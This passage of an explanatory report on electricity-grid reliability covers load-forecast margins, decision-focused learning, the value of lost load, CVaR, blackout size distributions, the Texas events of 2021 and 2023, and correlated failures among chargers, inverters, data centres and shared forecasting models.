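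Suppose a missing MWh costs $10,000 and a surplus one $50. The target is then the 99.5th percentile of load (10,000 ÷ 10,050). If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.6 GW, a little under 2 per cent of a 140 GW peak, the target is about 6.7 GW above the median. Load would still exceed it in about 44 hours a year.

The weakest assumption here is that forecast errors follow a normal distribution. PJM's day-ahead forecast for 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, was 9 GW too low. Under these assumptions, a daily peak forecast would miss by that much about once in ten years. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom produces very large errors more often. With the same standard deviation, its 99.5th percentile is 8.8 GW above the median. An operator that still planned for only 6.7 GW above the median would run short about twice as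 often as it intended, and by more on average. The expected shortage in MWh would be about nine times as large. Yet the forecast with t-distributed errors has a lower average error, 1.7 GW against 2.1 GW.

A forecasting model can learn the quantile directly if its training score adds a penalty of c_u for each MWh it falls short and c_o for each MWh it overshoots. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* emphasises the upper quantiles for this reason. It also reports how much extra capacity would cover 99.5 per cent of a model's under-forecasts, which operators can compare with their reserves. But a year of daily peaks gives only 365 errors, so any estimate of their 99.5th percentile depends on the two largest.

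### Whether reserves should carry the risk

Many engineers would say that a forecast should be a best estimate and that reserves exist to cover its errors. On paper, building the margin into the forecast has the same effect, since a forecast of 140 GW plus a reserve of 6.7 GW schedules as much capacity as a forecast of 146.7 GW. Keeping the two separate has advantages, though. Anyone can check a best estimate against the actual load, whereas a deliberate margin inside a forecast is hard to tell from an error. Different users of the forecast also need different margins. And if the forecaster and the reserve planner each add a margin without telling the other, customers pay for both.

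Separate reserves are therefore the better default, provided that someone sizes them to the day's uncertainty. A fixed requirement, such as enough to replace the largest power station, does not grow as a storm approaches. Keeping reserves separate also fails when they depend on the same weather as the load, because the cold that raises demand can freeze the plants held ready to meet it. Some reserve plants take a day or more to start, so the forecast determines whether they will be available. Some systems have no reserve step. For example, if a home battery's controller acts directly on a load forecast, any margin has to be in the forecast or the controller.

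Operators sometimes include the margin in the forecast. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) notes that staff at California's system operator may deliberately adjust load forecasts, for example to obtain more ramping capacity, which is generation that can change its output quickly. This is reasonable if the market software offers no better way to obtain that capacity. But staff should record the adjustment separately, or later tests will count it as forecast error.

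### Training a forecast on the cost of decisions

The newsvendor formula assigns the same cost to every missing MWh. On a real grid, a 1 GW error may cost almost nothing on a mild night but cause load shedding when every plant is already running. A newer approach, decision-focused learning, replaces the fixed prices with a simulation of what happens after the forecast. The forecaster predicts load, and an optimisation program uses the prediction to schedule plants or batteries. The simulation then applies the actual load and adds up the cost, including a penalty for any shortage. The training algorithm adjusts the forecaster to lower that cost.

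The last step is the difficult one because a small change in a forecast often leaves the best schedule unchanged, while a slightly larger one can change it abruptly. The training algorithm then has no slope to follow, so researchers usually smooth the optimisation problem.

*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) tests the method on a microgrid, a small local grid, with a battery, solar panels and a 40 kW connection to the main grid. Training the load forecaster on cost instead of squared error lowered the operating cost by 3.16 per cent, and doing the same for the solar forecaster lowered it by 3.01 per cent. Load shedding ranged from 20.4 kWh in one of the eight configurations to practically none in two others. The paper attributes the improvement to a load forecaster that had learned to avoid costly underestimates,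 which is the direction the newsvendor formula predicts. The amounts are tiny, however, since an average American home uses more than 20 kWh in a day. Several of the earlier studies listed in *Structured Differentiable Optimization* were also small, using standard test grids with only six or fourteen connection points.

A forecaster trained only on cost may also give predictions that suit one cost formula but mislead anyone who uses a different one. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) includes a compromise that adds a weighted measure of statistical accuracy to the cost in the training score. Changing the weight shows how much accuracy the forecaster loses for each dollar saved.

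Decision-focused learning makes the cost formula more important, because the forecaster is trained to minimize the cost it calculates. If the simulation underestimates the cost of a shortage or leaves out cascading failures, the resulting forecasts will do too little to prevent them. The method also needs examples of expensive days, which are as scarce here as in any other kind of training.

### What a missing megawatt-hour is worth

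Economists call the price of unserved electricity the value of lost load. They estimate it from surveys, what customers pay for backup power, or the output businesses lose without electricity.

FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) cites an estimate of the outages' cost by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Using economic output, electricity consumption and retail prices, the analysts valued each lost MWh at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households. They assumed an average outage of 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 MWh, and put the total loss at $4.3 billion, about $4,400 per MWh. They argued that if such a freeze comes once in ten years, it would be worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the outages.

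The household figure is 11.76 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a Texas household paid for power at the time. It is a poor measure of what heat is worth in freezing weather. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. FERC and NERC state that these calculations cannot accurately value the lives lost.

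Other estimates of the freeze's direct and indirect cost range from $80 billion to $130 billion. Dividing by the same 987,000 MWh gives $81,000 to $132,000 per MWh, although some of the damage would have occurred even if the power had stayed on. The next table shows how the choice of value changes the planning target in the earlier example. A surplus MWh still costs $50, and the standard deviation is still 2.6 GW.

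| Cost of a missing MWh | Target percentile | Margin above the median, normal errors | Margin above the median, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $118 | 70th | 1.4 GW | 0.9 GW |
| $4,400 | 98.9th | 5.9 GW | 6.5 GW |
| $10,000 | 99.5th | 6.7 GW | 8.8 GW |
| $100,000 | 99.95th | 8.6 GW | 19.4 GW |

Raising the value from $4,400 to $100,000 adds less than 3 GW if errors are normal, but about 13 GW if they are heavy-tailed. An operator that assigns blackouts the higher value therefore also needs to know the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution with the least data.

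A single price per MWh also treats all undelivered electricity the same. Cutting off seventy homes for an hour each counts the same as cutting off one home for seventy hours, though only the second is likely to freeze the pipes or endanger the people inside. A better objective would set a higher price on each successive hour of an outage, and a higher price still for customers who depend on medical equipment.

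### A saving that hides a blackout

Suppose a demand-shaping policy saves $10 million a year by charging and discharging batteries more aggressively, but raises the annual chance of a $2 billion blackout by one percentage point. On average, the added risk costs 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million a year, so the policy has a net loss of $10 million a year.

The operating record would probably suggest otherwise. The chance of getting through five years without an added blackout is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 per cent, and the utility would then see $50 million in savings and no harm. It would need 69 years of operation for an even chance of seeing at least one added blackout, and about 300 years for a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the utility would have to distinguish it from blackouts that would have happened anyway. A learned controller that improves itself using data from five years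 of its own operation would have the same problem, because in about 95 cases out of 100 the data would include the savings but no added blackout.

The policy breaks even if it adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk of a blackout. It is a net benefit at 0.4 points and a net loss at 0.6, but the utility can't tell from operating records which figure is right. It has to estimate the risk from engineering studies, simulated storms and near misses, and include it in the objective before the software starts optimising.

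One way to include it is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. For a confidence level α, the usual formula is:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / (1 − α)

The minimising t is the loss at which the worst cases begin, and the second term is the average amount by which losses in those cases exceed t. In the example, one in five of the worst 5 per cent of years contains the added blackout. Ignoring other blackouts, the average loss in those worst years is therefore about $390 million after the saving, compared with zero without the policy. A planner can minimise average cost plus some multiple of CVaR, or cap CVaR and minimise average cost within that limit. Either approach makes the policy look far worse than average cost alone does.

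CVaR can miss risks too. For this policy, the average cost over the worst 1 per cent of years is $1.99 billion, and it stays the same if the added risk triples to three percentage points, because every year in that 1 per cent already contains a blackout. CVaR also depends entirely on the cases the planner includes. In a twenty-year record, the worst 5 per cent is a single year. If none of the simulated storms combines extreme cold with frozen gas wells, a controller can achieve an excellent CVaR and still fail in a storm that does.

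### How large blackouts get

The blackout in this example had a fixed size, but real ones range from a few streets to tens of millions of people. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and their colleagues found that blackout sizes in North American records have a power-law tail. The probability of a blackout larger than x is proportional to x^−α, which falls much more slowly than it would under a normal distribution. If α were 1.2, blackouts ten times as large would be about sixteen times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes would contribute almost two-thirds as much to total losses as the range below it. An objective that counts only frequent, small interruptions would then leave out much of those losses.

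If α were 1 or less, the average blackout size would be mathematically infinite, and so would CVaR. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) explains that simple estimates from all the data give an α below 1, but methods that focus on the largest events clearly point to a finite average.

Carreras and colleagues explain the pattern with a model called OPA, described in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020). In the model, demand grows by about 2 per cent a year. Lines fail at random, and power is redirected around them. This may overload other lines, which can also fail, and the cascade continues until no more lines fail. The next day, the lines involved in the blackout are repaired and strengthened. Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and upgrades after blackouts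 pull it back. In this account, the grid settles close to the point where large cascades are possible, which physicists call self-organised criticality.

In earlier simulations with OPA, Carreras, Dobson, Newman and a colleague found that measures to prevent small blackouts could sometimes make large ones more frequent. In the model, small blackouts lead to upgrades where the grid is weak. Without those upgrades, the lines carry more and more load until a larger failure occurs.

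The 2020 study tested demand shaping by adding sudden bursts of demand to a simulated grid of 400 nodes, along with smart devices that postponed them while total demand was high. With small bursts, blackouts stayed about as rare as in a grid without bursts. Medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common, but very large ones did not. With larger bursts, blackouts were more frequent, and many now happened at night or early in the morning, when the postponed demand returned. Carreras and colleagues considered this an improvement on other controls they had studied, which could not move demand to quieter hours.

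Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found that the waiting times between blackouts and their dependence on the season do not fit the standard model of self-organised criticality. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes* attributes the power law to the sizes of cities, which follow a similar distribution. If a cascade splits the grid into islands, the size of the largest city in an island without enough power determines how many people lose supply. Some other models produce very small and very large blackouts, with few in between. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) tried to reconcile these findings by varying how much overload a line tolerates and how overloaded lines fail.

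The evidence that blackout sizes have a heavy tail is much stronger than the evidence that preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely. If city sizes explain the tail, there is no reason to expect this effect. The model also assumes that the grid's owner strengthens lines only after they fail, whereas real planners can act on measurements of line loading. Still, a utility could behave like the model's owner if it used demand shaping to prevent small outages and then postponed upgrades because the outages had stopped. A utility using demand shaping should therefore judge the programme by how close its lines run to their limits as well as by how many outages occur.

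### Gas sites that lost power in the 2021 Texas freeze

Early on 15 February 2021, Texas power plants were failing so fast that the whole system could have blacked out without load shedding, ERCOT told Congress in answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). By 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and it maintained them for nearly three days. From that morning until the afternoon of the 17th, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable. The main cause was freezing equipment, followed by gas supply problems.

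Some of the cuts made the gas shortage worse, because the wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors that supply fuel to power plants often run on electricity. Some of these sites lost power because they had signed up for demand response. Power Magazine describes contracts that let ERCOT interrupt large industrial customers when the grid had less than 1,750 MW to spare. It cites a newspaper analysis that found several dozen cases in which sites at the centre of the Permian Basin, the largest US oil and gas field, lost power this way. One site gave up 5.1 MW. Other sites lost power in the ordinary load shedding, because most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed lacked the protected status of hospitals and police stations.

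The programme's objective was to reduce load, and by that measure each of these sites was a success. Suppose a site that draws 5 MW handles the gas for a 100 MW power plant. Interrupting it reduces load by 5 MW but may soon take 100 MW of generation off the grid. A programme that pays the same rate for every megawatt of reduction treats this site the same as a warehouse. With that objective, better forecasting or faster switching would only cut the site's power sooner.

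It is hard to say how much harm this did. ERCOT has said the effect of the demand response cuts on gas supply is unclear, and much gas equipment was freezing anyway. FERC and NERC concluded that load shedding as a whole contributed to the decline in gas supply, and that ERCOT had not anticipated this because local utilities choose which circuits to cut.

In these accounts, companies chose to enrol their sites, ERCOT called on them under a fixed rule, and utilities shed load using lists their staff had prepared. None of this involved a learned system, but an optimiser given the same contracts and lists would have made the same mistake. FERC and NERC recommended that critical gas facilities stop buying interruptible power. Their follow-up on the recommendations, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2022), reports that Texas adopted a map of its critical gas and electric facilities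 in April 2022.

### Missing reserves on 6 September 2023

Two and a half years later, on 6 September 2023, ERCOT had an emergency in which its count of reserves turned out to be wrong. The afternoon was hot, with little wind in the north and west, and ERCOT began using reserves to serve load at 2:57 p.m. Solar output fell as the sun set. South Texas still had some generation available, but using all of it overloaded a transmission line to the rest of the state, so operators had to hold part of it back.

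At 7:10 p.m. the frequency started to fall. ERCOT's monitor still showed more than 2,000 MW of capacity that should have responded automatically and stopped the decline. According to *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2023), control room staff decided the figure was suspect and acted on the frequency instead. The frequency fell to 59.77 Hz, against a normal minimum of 59.9 Hz. At 7:25 p.m. ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency, which let it call on large customers that had agreed to be cut off. Twelve minutes later the frequency was back at 60 Hz, and no other customers lost power.

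ERCOT's regular scores showed little sign of trouble. The same presentation reports that the day-ahead forecast of net load (load minus wind and solar output) was meeting its target for average error. ERCOT's measure of frequency control was 174.84 per cent over the previous twelve months, well above its target of 140 per cent. Both scores are averages, and fifteen bad minutes hardly affect them.

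One possible reason for a misleading count is that batteries had sold reserves without holding enough energy to deliver them. Woodfin did not name this as the cause, and ERCOT was still investigating when he presented his account. But ERCOT had documented the problem nine days before the emergency. Woodfin and Seely (2023), in *NPRR Comments and Position Statement*, reported that from 1 June to 24 August an average of about 25 per cent of the batteries providing upward reserves held too little charge to deliver them in full. The median shortfall was about 7 per cent of the hour's obligation. Some batteries had failed to deliver when called, though other resources had usually filled the gap. Woodfin and Ögelman (2023), in *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review*, reported that batteries had nevertheless helped on the tightest days of that summer.

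Reserve payments can give an owner a reason to let a battery run low. ERCOT pays for each megawatt of reserve held ready for an hour, but rarely calls on the full amount for the whole hour. An owner can therefore earn more by selling some of the stored energy, unless the likely penalty for failing a call is larger than the price of that energy. At least some owners use AI for such decisions. Gridmatic, for example, describes itself as an AI-enabled power marketer that operates batteries and optimises their revenue. No public evidence connects its software, or any other machine-learning system, with the events of 6 September.

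Conventional software did play a part that evening. ERCOT's dispatch program set power plants' output by solving an optimisation problem with fixed rules, and 80 MW of fast reserves switched on automatically when the frequency fell. People decided to hold back generation in South Texas, distrust the reserve figure and declare an emergency.

ERCOT had proposed a remedy in June, before the emergency. A battery that sold 50 MW of responsive reserve would need 50 MWh stored at the start of the hour, and the requirement would fall steadily to zero by the end. Two other reserve products required enough energy for two and four hours. ERCOT's board approved the proposal in October and also asked for stronger financial penalties. In January 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas sent the proposal back. Utility Dive reports that the commissioners feared the rules would slow battery construction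 when the state needed every megawatt of fast, flexible capacity.

The commission approved a weaker version in April 2024, which took effect that June, according to ERCOT's *NPRR1186*. It requires battery owners to give ERCOT more information about their batteries' energy levels but drops the compliance requirement. ERCOT also withdrew a companion rule on failures to deliver reserves, according to its *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186* (2024). The visibility of battery charge remained a concern. ERCOT's *NPRR1326* (2026), which a retail electricity company proposed that March, adds battery charge to the display that tracks reserve capacity. ERCOT lists the rule as approved.

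### Penalties and hard limits

The Texas dispute was partly about how to put a safety requirement into an objective. A penalty worsens the optimiser's score for each violation but still allows violations when the gain is large enough, whereas a hard limit rules out certain actions regardless of the gain. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, warn that "soft penalties are not hard feasibility" and that rare conditions can account for most of the social cost.

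A fixed penalty for failing to hold reserve is weakest during a shortage, when the grid most needs the reserve. If a battery owner pays $500 for each MWh missing from its reserve, the penalty is enough on an ordinary evening, when energy sells for $60 per MWh. When the grid is running out of power and energy sells for $2,000, the owner earns more by selling the reserve and paying the penalty. The penalty therefore has to rise with the price of energy or exceed the highest price the market allows.

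A hard limit avoids this problem but can hold back energy in an emergency. Eolian, a battery company, raised this objection to ERCOT's rule. Woodfin and Seely rejected most of Eolian's arguments but agreed that the rule could keep energy in storage that the grid needed immediately when a battery had sold two-hour or four-hour reserves for several hours in a row. ERCOT offered to reconsider that part of the rule. A sensible exception would allow the system operator, but nobody with a financial interest, to release the stored energy.

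Hard limits can also conflict. If a program has to serve all load, keep every line within its rating and hold a fixed reserve, there may be no schedule that does all three, and the program will return no answer. Its designers have to decide beforehand which limit the program may break first and by how much. On 6 September, ERCOT's operators had to make that choice in the control room, between an overloaded line and a grid-wide emergency.

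## Keeping many controllers from acting at once

Limits like those in the previous section apply to one program or one battery at a time. A car charger can stay within every limit its designers set and still contribute to a dangerous surge, because the surge depends on how many other chargers start in the same minute. One charger draws about 7 kW, too little for any grid operator to notice, but a million starting together add 7 GW.

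In a correlated failure, many components fail or act wrongly together because they share a cause. Controllers on a grid can share a signal (one price or one clock time), a setting (one voltage or frequency at which they disconnect), or a model or supplier. These causes need different remedies. For example, a random delay spreads out the response to a price, but it doesn't correct a forecasting model that makes the same mistake in several control rooms.

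### How errors add up

Suppose a region has N controllers, and each misses its intended load by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ megawatts. The correlation between any two errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of N individual variances of σ² and N(N − 1) shared terms of ρσ². The standard deviation of the total is therefore:

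σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to a fleet with a combined σ of 2,000 MW, divided first among 100 controllers and then among 10,000.

| Correlation ρ | 100 controllers, 20 MW each | 10,000 controllers, 0.2 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 MW | 20 MW |
| 0.01 | 282 MW | 201 MW |
| 0.1 | 660 MW | 633 MW |
| 1 | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |

With 100 controllers, even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors more than triples the total error compared with independent errors. Dividing the fleet into smaller devices then hardly helps, because only the unrelated part of the errors cancels out. An aggregator's claim that its fleet is safe because it is spread over 10,000 homes holds only if the errors in those homes are close to independent.

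The correlation can also change with conditions. Suppose 100 controllers have errors that are independent in 99 per cent of hours and identical in the other 1 per cent. Over a full year, a tester would measure a correlation of 0.01 and calculate a standard deviation of 282 MW for the total error. In the 88 hours when the errors are identical, the standard deviation is 2,000 MW. Devices with a shared trip threshold behave much like this, since they show no sign of acting together until the grid reaches the threshold. A utility therefore needs a separate estimate of ρ for stressed conditions.

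### One price or one clock time

On the example grid in the first section, with 60 GW of machines online, 7 GW of new load would lower the frequency by almost 0.9 Hz per second. With no response, relays would start disconnecting customers in less than a second.

In Britain, the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* guard against simultaneous switching by requiring each charge point to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. Manufacturers must also allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely, up to 1,800 seconds. Owners can cancel the delay. It does not apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or if the charge point is providing a response service to the grid, where a wait of several minutes could defeat the purpose. With the default delay, a million charge points would add an average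 of 700 MW a minute instead of 7 GW at once, and with the longest delay, about 230 MW a minute.

The delay is more useful because the same regulations also encourage a common start time. The UK government defines weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., and a new charger's preset charging hours must avoid them, as the standards body BSI explains in *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*. If many owners plug in at 6 p.m. and keep a preset that begins when the peak ends, their cars will all be due to start charging at 10 p.m.

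A random delay protects the grid's frequency but does little to reduce the peak load on the local transformer. A car that needs 14 kWh charges for two hours at 7 kW, so with random delays of up to ten minutes, all million cars would still be charging together for at least 110 minutes.

Load can also surge when a demand-response event ends, an effect known as rebound. For example, 100,000 air conditioners that draw 3 kW each and normally run half the time have a combined load of about 150 MW. If an aggregator switches them off for two hours and then releases them together, nearly every house is too warm and nearly every unit starts. The load jumps to almost 300 MW, about 150 MW above normal, and stays high until the houses cool.

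The surge can even come before the event. Neumann and Blaschke (2026), reviewed in Hirth's *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), simulated home batteries in Germany with higher network charges at critical hours fixed in advance. The year's highest load moved to an hour when the batteries were charging in preparation for the critical hours.

Field studies have found new peaks too. In an Alberta experiment covering 202 car owners in the second half of 2023, Bailey and colleagues rewarded owners for charging at home during set hours, mostly overnight. The rewards more than doubled the number of overloads on virtual transformers serving ten vehicles each, while having a central system manage the charging halved them. In Danish meter data, including a week in April 2025 at a substation serving many electric cars, Brylle and colleagues found that 76 per cent of overloads fell in the night hours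 when power was cheap. Both results come from Hirth's review, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026). In a British trial with 708 home battery installations, published in 2026, Lopez Garcia and colleagues found that households' imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., when the cheapest price began. That peak was about 40 per cent higher than the evening peak before the batteries were installed.

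Simulations often predict much larger effects, with local peaks doubling or tripling. The economist Lion Hirth argues that most of them leave out how the market responds. In 34 of the 38 car-charging simulations in the review, the researchers fixed prices in advance, regardless of how many cars charged. In a real market, millions of cars charging at 2 a.m. would raise the price for that hour, and some would move to 3 a.m. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half with a car that charges according to the hourly price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent, after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars use. When prices responded to charging across the country, the peak rose by 5 per cent. For home batteries, the peak rose by 83 per cent with fixed prices and fell by 6 per cent when prices responded.

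The field trials in Alberta and Britain don't contradict this, because they used fixed cheap hours, and a fixed price can't rise on a night when too many devices respond. The argument is a good reason to prefer market prices to fixed windows. But it assumes that retailers anticipate their customers' response when they buy power, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet do so. A national price also can't prevent peaks in local grids. When only a quarter of the country's local grids had this many cars, the peak in those grids rose by 78 per cent. The model works in steps of an hour or, in one variant, a quarter of an hour, so it can't show what happens in the first few seconds, when a random delay matters most. Identical batteries can also shift together from one cheap hour to the next, an oscillation that the next section covers.

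A local limit can reduce congestion when the national price does not. In Utrecht, Brinkel and colleagues tested public chargers that followed market prices plus a network charge that rose with the load on the transformer. They also capped cheap charging to avoid a delayed peak. The transformers were congested 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent under uncontrolled charging.

Large industrial loads follow prices as well. Fingrid (2026), the Finnish system operator, reported in February that more than 2,000 MW of electric boilers had entered service in Finland in five years. Consumption is harder to forecast because it is uncertain how strongly such loads respond to the day-ahead price. Fingrid is therefore recruiting companies with boilers larger than 10 MW to send it their consumption plans during the winter of 2026–27.

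### One trip setting

Germany's older connection rules required solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output to grid current, to disconnect when the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there was little solar power. By about 2011 the rule applied to many gigawatts of solar capacity, while the continental European grid held 3 GW of fast reserve. Even with every inverter working correctly, a moderate surplus of power on a sunny day could have pushed the frequency past the limit and switched off much of Germany's solar output almost at once. A 2012 ordinance required grid companies to have roughly 300,000 of the larger installations modified. Technicians reset the inverters to reduce their output gradually or to disconnect at different frequencies.

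Data centres in northern Virginia have a similar problem with voltage. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what happened after a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line on the evening of 10 July 2024. The line's breakers opened and automatically closed again several times, in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so each attempt caused another short circuit, and voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but many data centres had a control that counts dips and, typically after three in a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it data-centre load.

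Each rule made sense on its own. Many line faults are brief, so reclosing a breaker often restores service, and a data-centre owner has reason to distrust a supply that dips three times in a minute. The large loss came from the combined effect of the two rules at many sites.

A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. A conductor pulled free of its fitting on another 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating, according to preliminary findings in Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The line's protection worked correctly, but PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. The drop in power flow raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid about a minute later. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest it has seen. The frequency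 reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

The data centres' backup systems kept the computers running, as their owners intended. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the sites were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early. PJM had faced the same problem with wind and solar inverters and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

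NERC had warned about such losses before the July event, in a Level 3 alert issued on 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), this is NERC's most serious type of alert and only the third it has issued. Planning studies had not predicted the earlier losses (NERC, 2026). The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings and maximum ramp rates, studying which faults could make many sites drop together, and testing sites before they enter service. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

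Binding rules are on the way. In July FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of 2026, and both NERC and PJM sent FERC proposals in November, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The first set will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

The size threshold may be another gap. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's May alert described plans to register sites of 20 MW or more, but the October draft covered only those of at least 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or above. If 78 sites drew 49 MW each, all would be exempt, yet together they could cause a loss as large as the one in July. A higher threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it applies to each site separately,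 while the danger depends on how many sites respond together.

AI played no part in the German inverter and Virginia data centre failures. The equipment followed fixed rules that engineers had written down, so anyone who collected the settings could have added up the likely response. A utility can add up the responses of learned controllers in the same way, but their thresholds are harder to find. A learned battery controller might stop charging at a certain combination of voltage, price and temperature that nobody chose. That combination would not appear in any list of settings, so the utility would have to find it by testing. Copies of one trained controller that receive the same inputs will normally respond in the same way, as inverters built to the same rule did.

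Germany's retrofit took years, but a company can update the software in a fleet of home batteries overnight. This makes a bad setting easier to correct, but also easier to install everywhere at once. Research on how this might go wrong with AI is at an early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by trading agents among its scenarios for a smart grid. Such a scenario identifies a failure to test for, but can't show how likely it is.

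### One supplier or one model

Many load forecasts can come from the same supplier, as Itron's share of about 65 per cent in 2023 shows. Itron's customers can have the same code, default settings and updates, but their forecasts need not be identical, because each customer has its own load data and may choose its own weather data. If the double-counting of holidays that ERCOT found after its upgrade had affected every Itron customer, forecasts across much of the continent would have been too low over the weekend of Winter Storm Elliott.

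Using several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The Southwest Power Pool had forecasting systems from General Electric and Enverus as well as its own, but its peak forecasts during Elliott were still off by 9 per cent, S&P Global reported. Most of the forecasts that FERC and NERC examined after the storm were too low. Shared errors are especially harmful in such a storm because operators count on importing power from their neighbours, who won't have much to spare if they have also forecast too little load.

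When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 with a model of firms that rank job applicants. In the model, a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own method, so every firm has a reason to adopt it. Yet the firms as a group can end up with worse hires, because they lose the benefit of independent judgements, where one firm may recognise a good applicant whom another has overlooked.

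The formula for correlated errors shows how the same effect can arise on the grid. Suppose each of nine operators can forecast its load with an error whose standard deviation is 2.2 GW using its own model, or 2.0 GW using a common one. If the separate models have independent errors, the total error across all nine has a standard deviation of 6.6 GW. With the common model, a correlation of 0.1 between the operators' errors raises it to 8.0 GW. The continent would then need more reserves, even though each operator's own forecast had improved.

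Experience during Elliott suggests that separate models would not be independent, which weakens the case against sharing one. If the weather gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the total is 14.8 GW, and the shared model does better as long as the correlation between its errors stays below about 0.63. A single well-tested model can therefore beat several poor ones, even for the system as a whole. A large supplier can learn from mistakes in many regions, while a small utility may lack the staff to maintain a good model of its own. ERCOT's experience during Elliott supports this, since its own forecaster said the backup did worse than Itron's models would have.

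A model that forecast well in past storms can still fail after a faulty update next month. It is probably best to use the most accurate model for the main forecast, even if the neighbours use it too, and to keep a second model that the same update cannot affect.

### Checking and limiting the combined response

Testing one device at a time misses most of these problems. A better test runs many copies of the actual control software through the same simulated event and measures how much load moves in the same second, minute and hour. The events should include a sudden price drop, the end of a demand-response call, a frequency disturbance and repeated faults. In its alert, NERC suggests testing data centres with voltage 10 per cent above and below normal, where possible. A site that disconnects after three dips might pass that test, so testers should also replay the whole 82-second sequence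 from July 2024.

The results need to cover local areas as well as regions. A useful measure is the coincidence factor, the combined peak divided by the sum of the individual peaks. In Hirth's simulation with fixed prices, it rose from 0.30 to 0.66 as cars were added. The national average can be moderate even when nearly every car in one neighbourhood charges at once.

Staggering is the cheapest remedy. Random delays keep devices from responding to a signal all at once, and varied thresholds keep them from switching together because they share a setting. After a demand-response event, an aggregator can release air conditioners in groups, so that the first houses have begun to cool before the last units start. Testers should check that the delays differ between devices, because devices that start their random-number generators from the same value will all choose the same delay.

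Ramp limits restrict how fast load can rise or fall. They matter most when load returns after an emergency, and NERC advises operators to include reconnection ramp rates in their agreements with large customers. At 100 MW a minute, the 3,800 MW lost in July 2026 would take 38 minutes to return. But a ramp limit also slows a battery or charger that could help stop a fall in frequency. Britain's random delay avoids this problem because response services are exempt from it. Exempt devices can still act together, however, so the operator needs to know how large that group is.

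Another safeguard is a cap on how much load one command can move, set below the sudden loss the grid can absorb. With a cap of 500 MW, an aggregator would need 14 commands to start 7 GW of chargers, and staff or software could check the grid between commands. The cap would also limit what an attacker could do with a single command. But five aggregators, each obeying the cap, could still move 2.5 GW together in response to the same price. They can't see each other's fleets, so the system operator has to set a limit on the total. Software updates need a similar cap, with each new version going to a small share of devices first.

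For forecasts, the main safeguard is an independent second model. If the errors of two forecasts each have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is ρ, the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + ρ)/2). Averaging therefore reduces the error by only 2.5 per cent when the correlation is 0.9, but by 19 per cent when it is 0.3. To keep the correlation low, the second forecast should use a different weather provider, training history and code. Even a less accurate model can be useful as an alarm if it makes different mistakes.

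An operator should measure the correlation between the two models' errors on the held-out storms as well as on ordinary days. Two models that make different errors in May could make similar ones in January if both learned about cold weather from the same few mornings.

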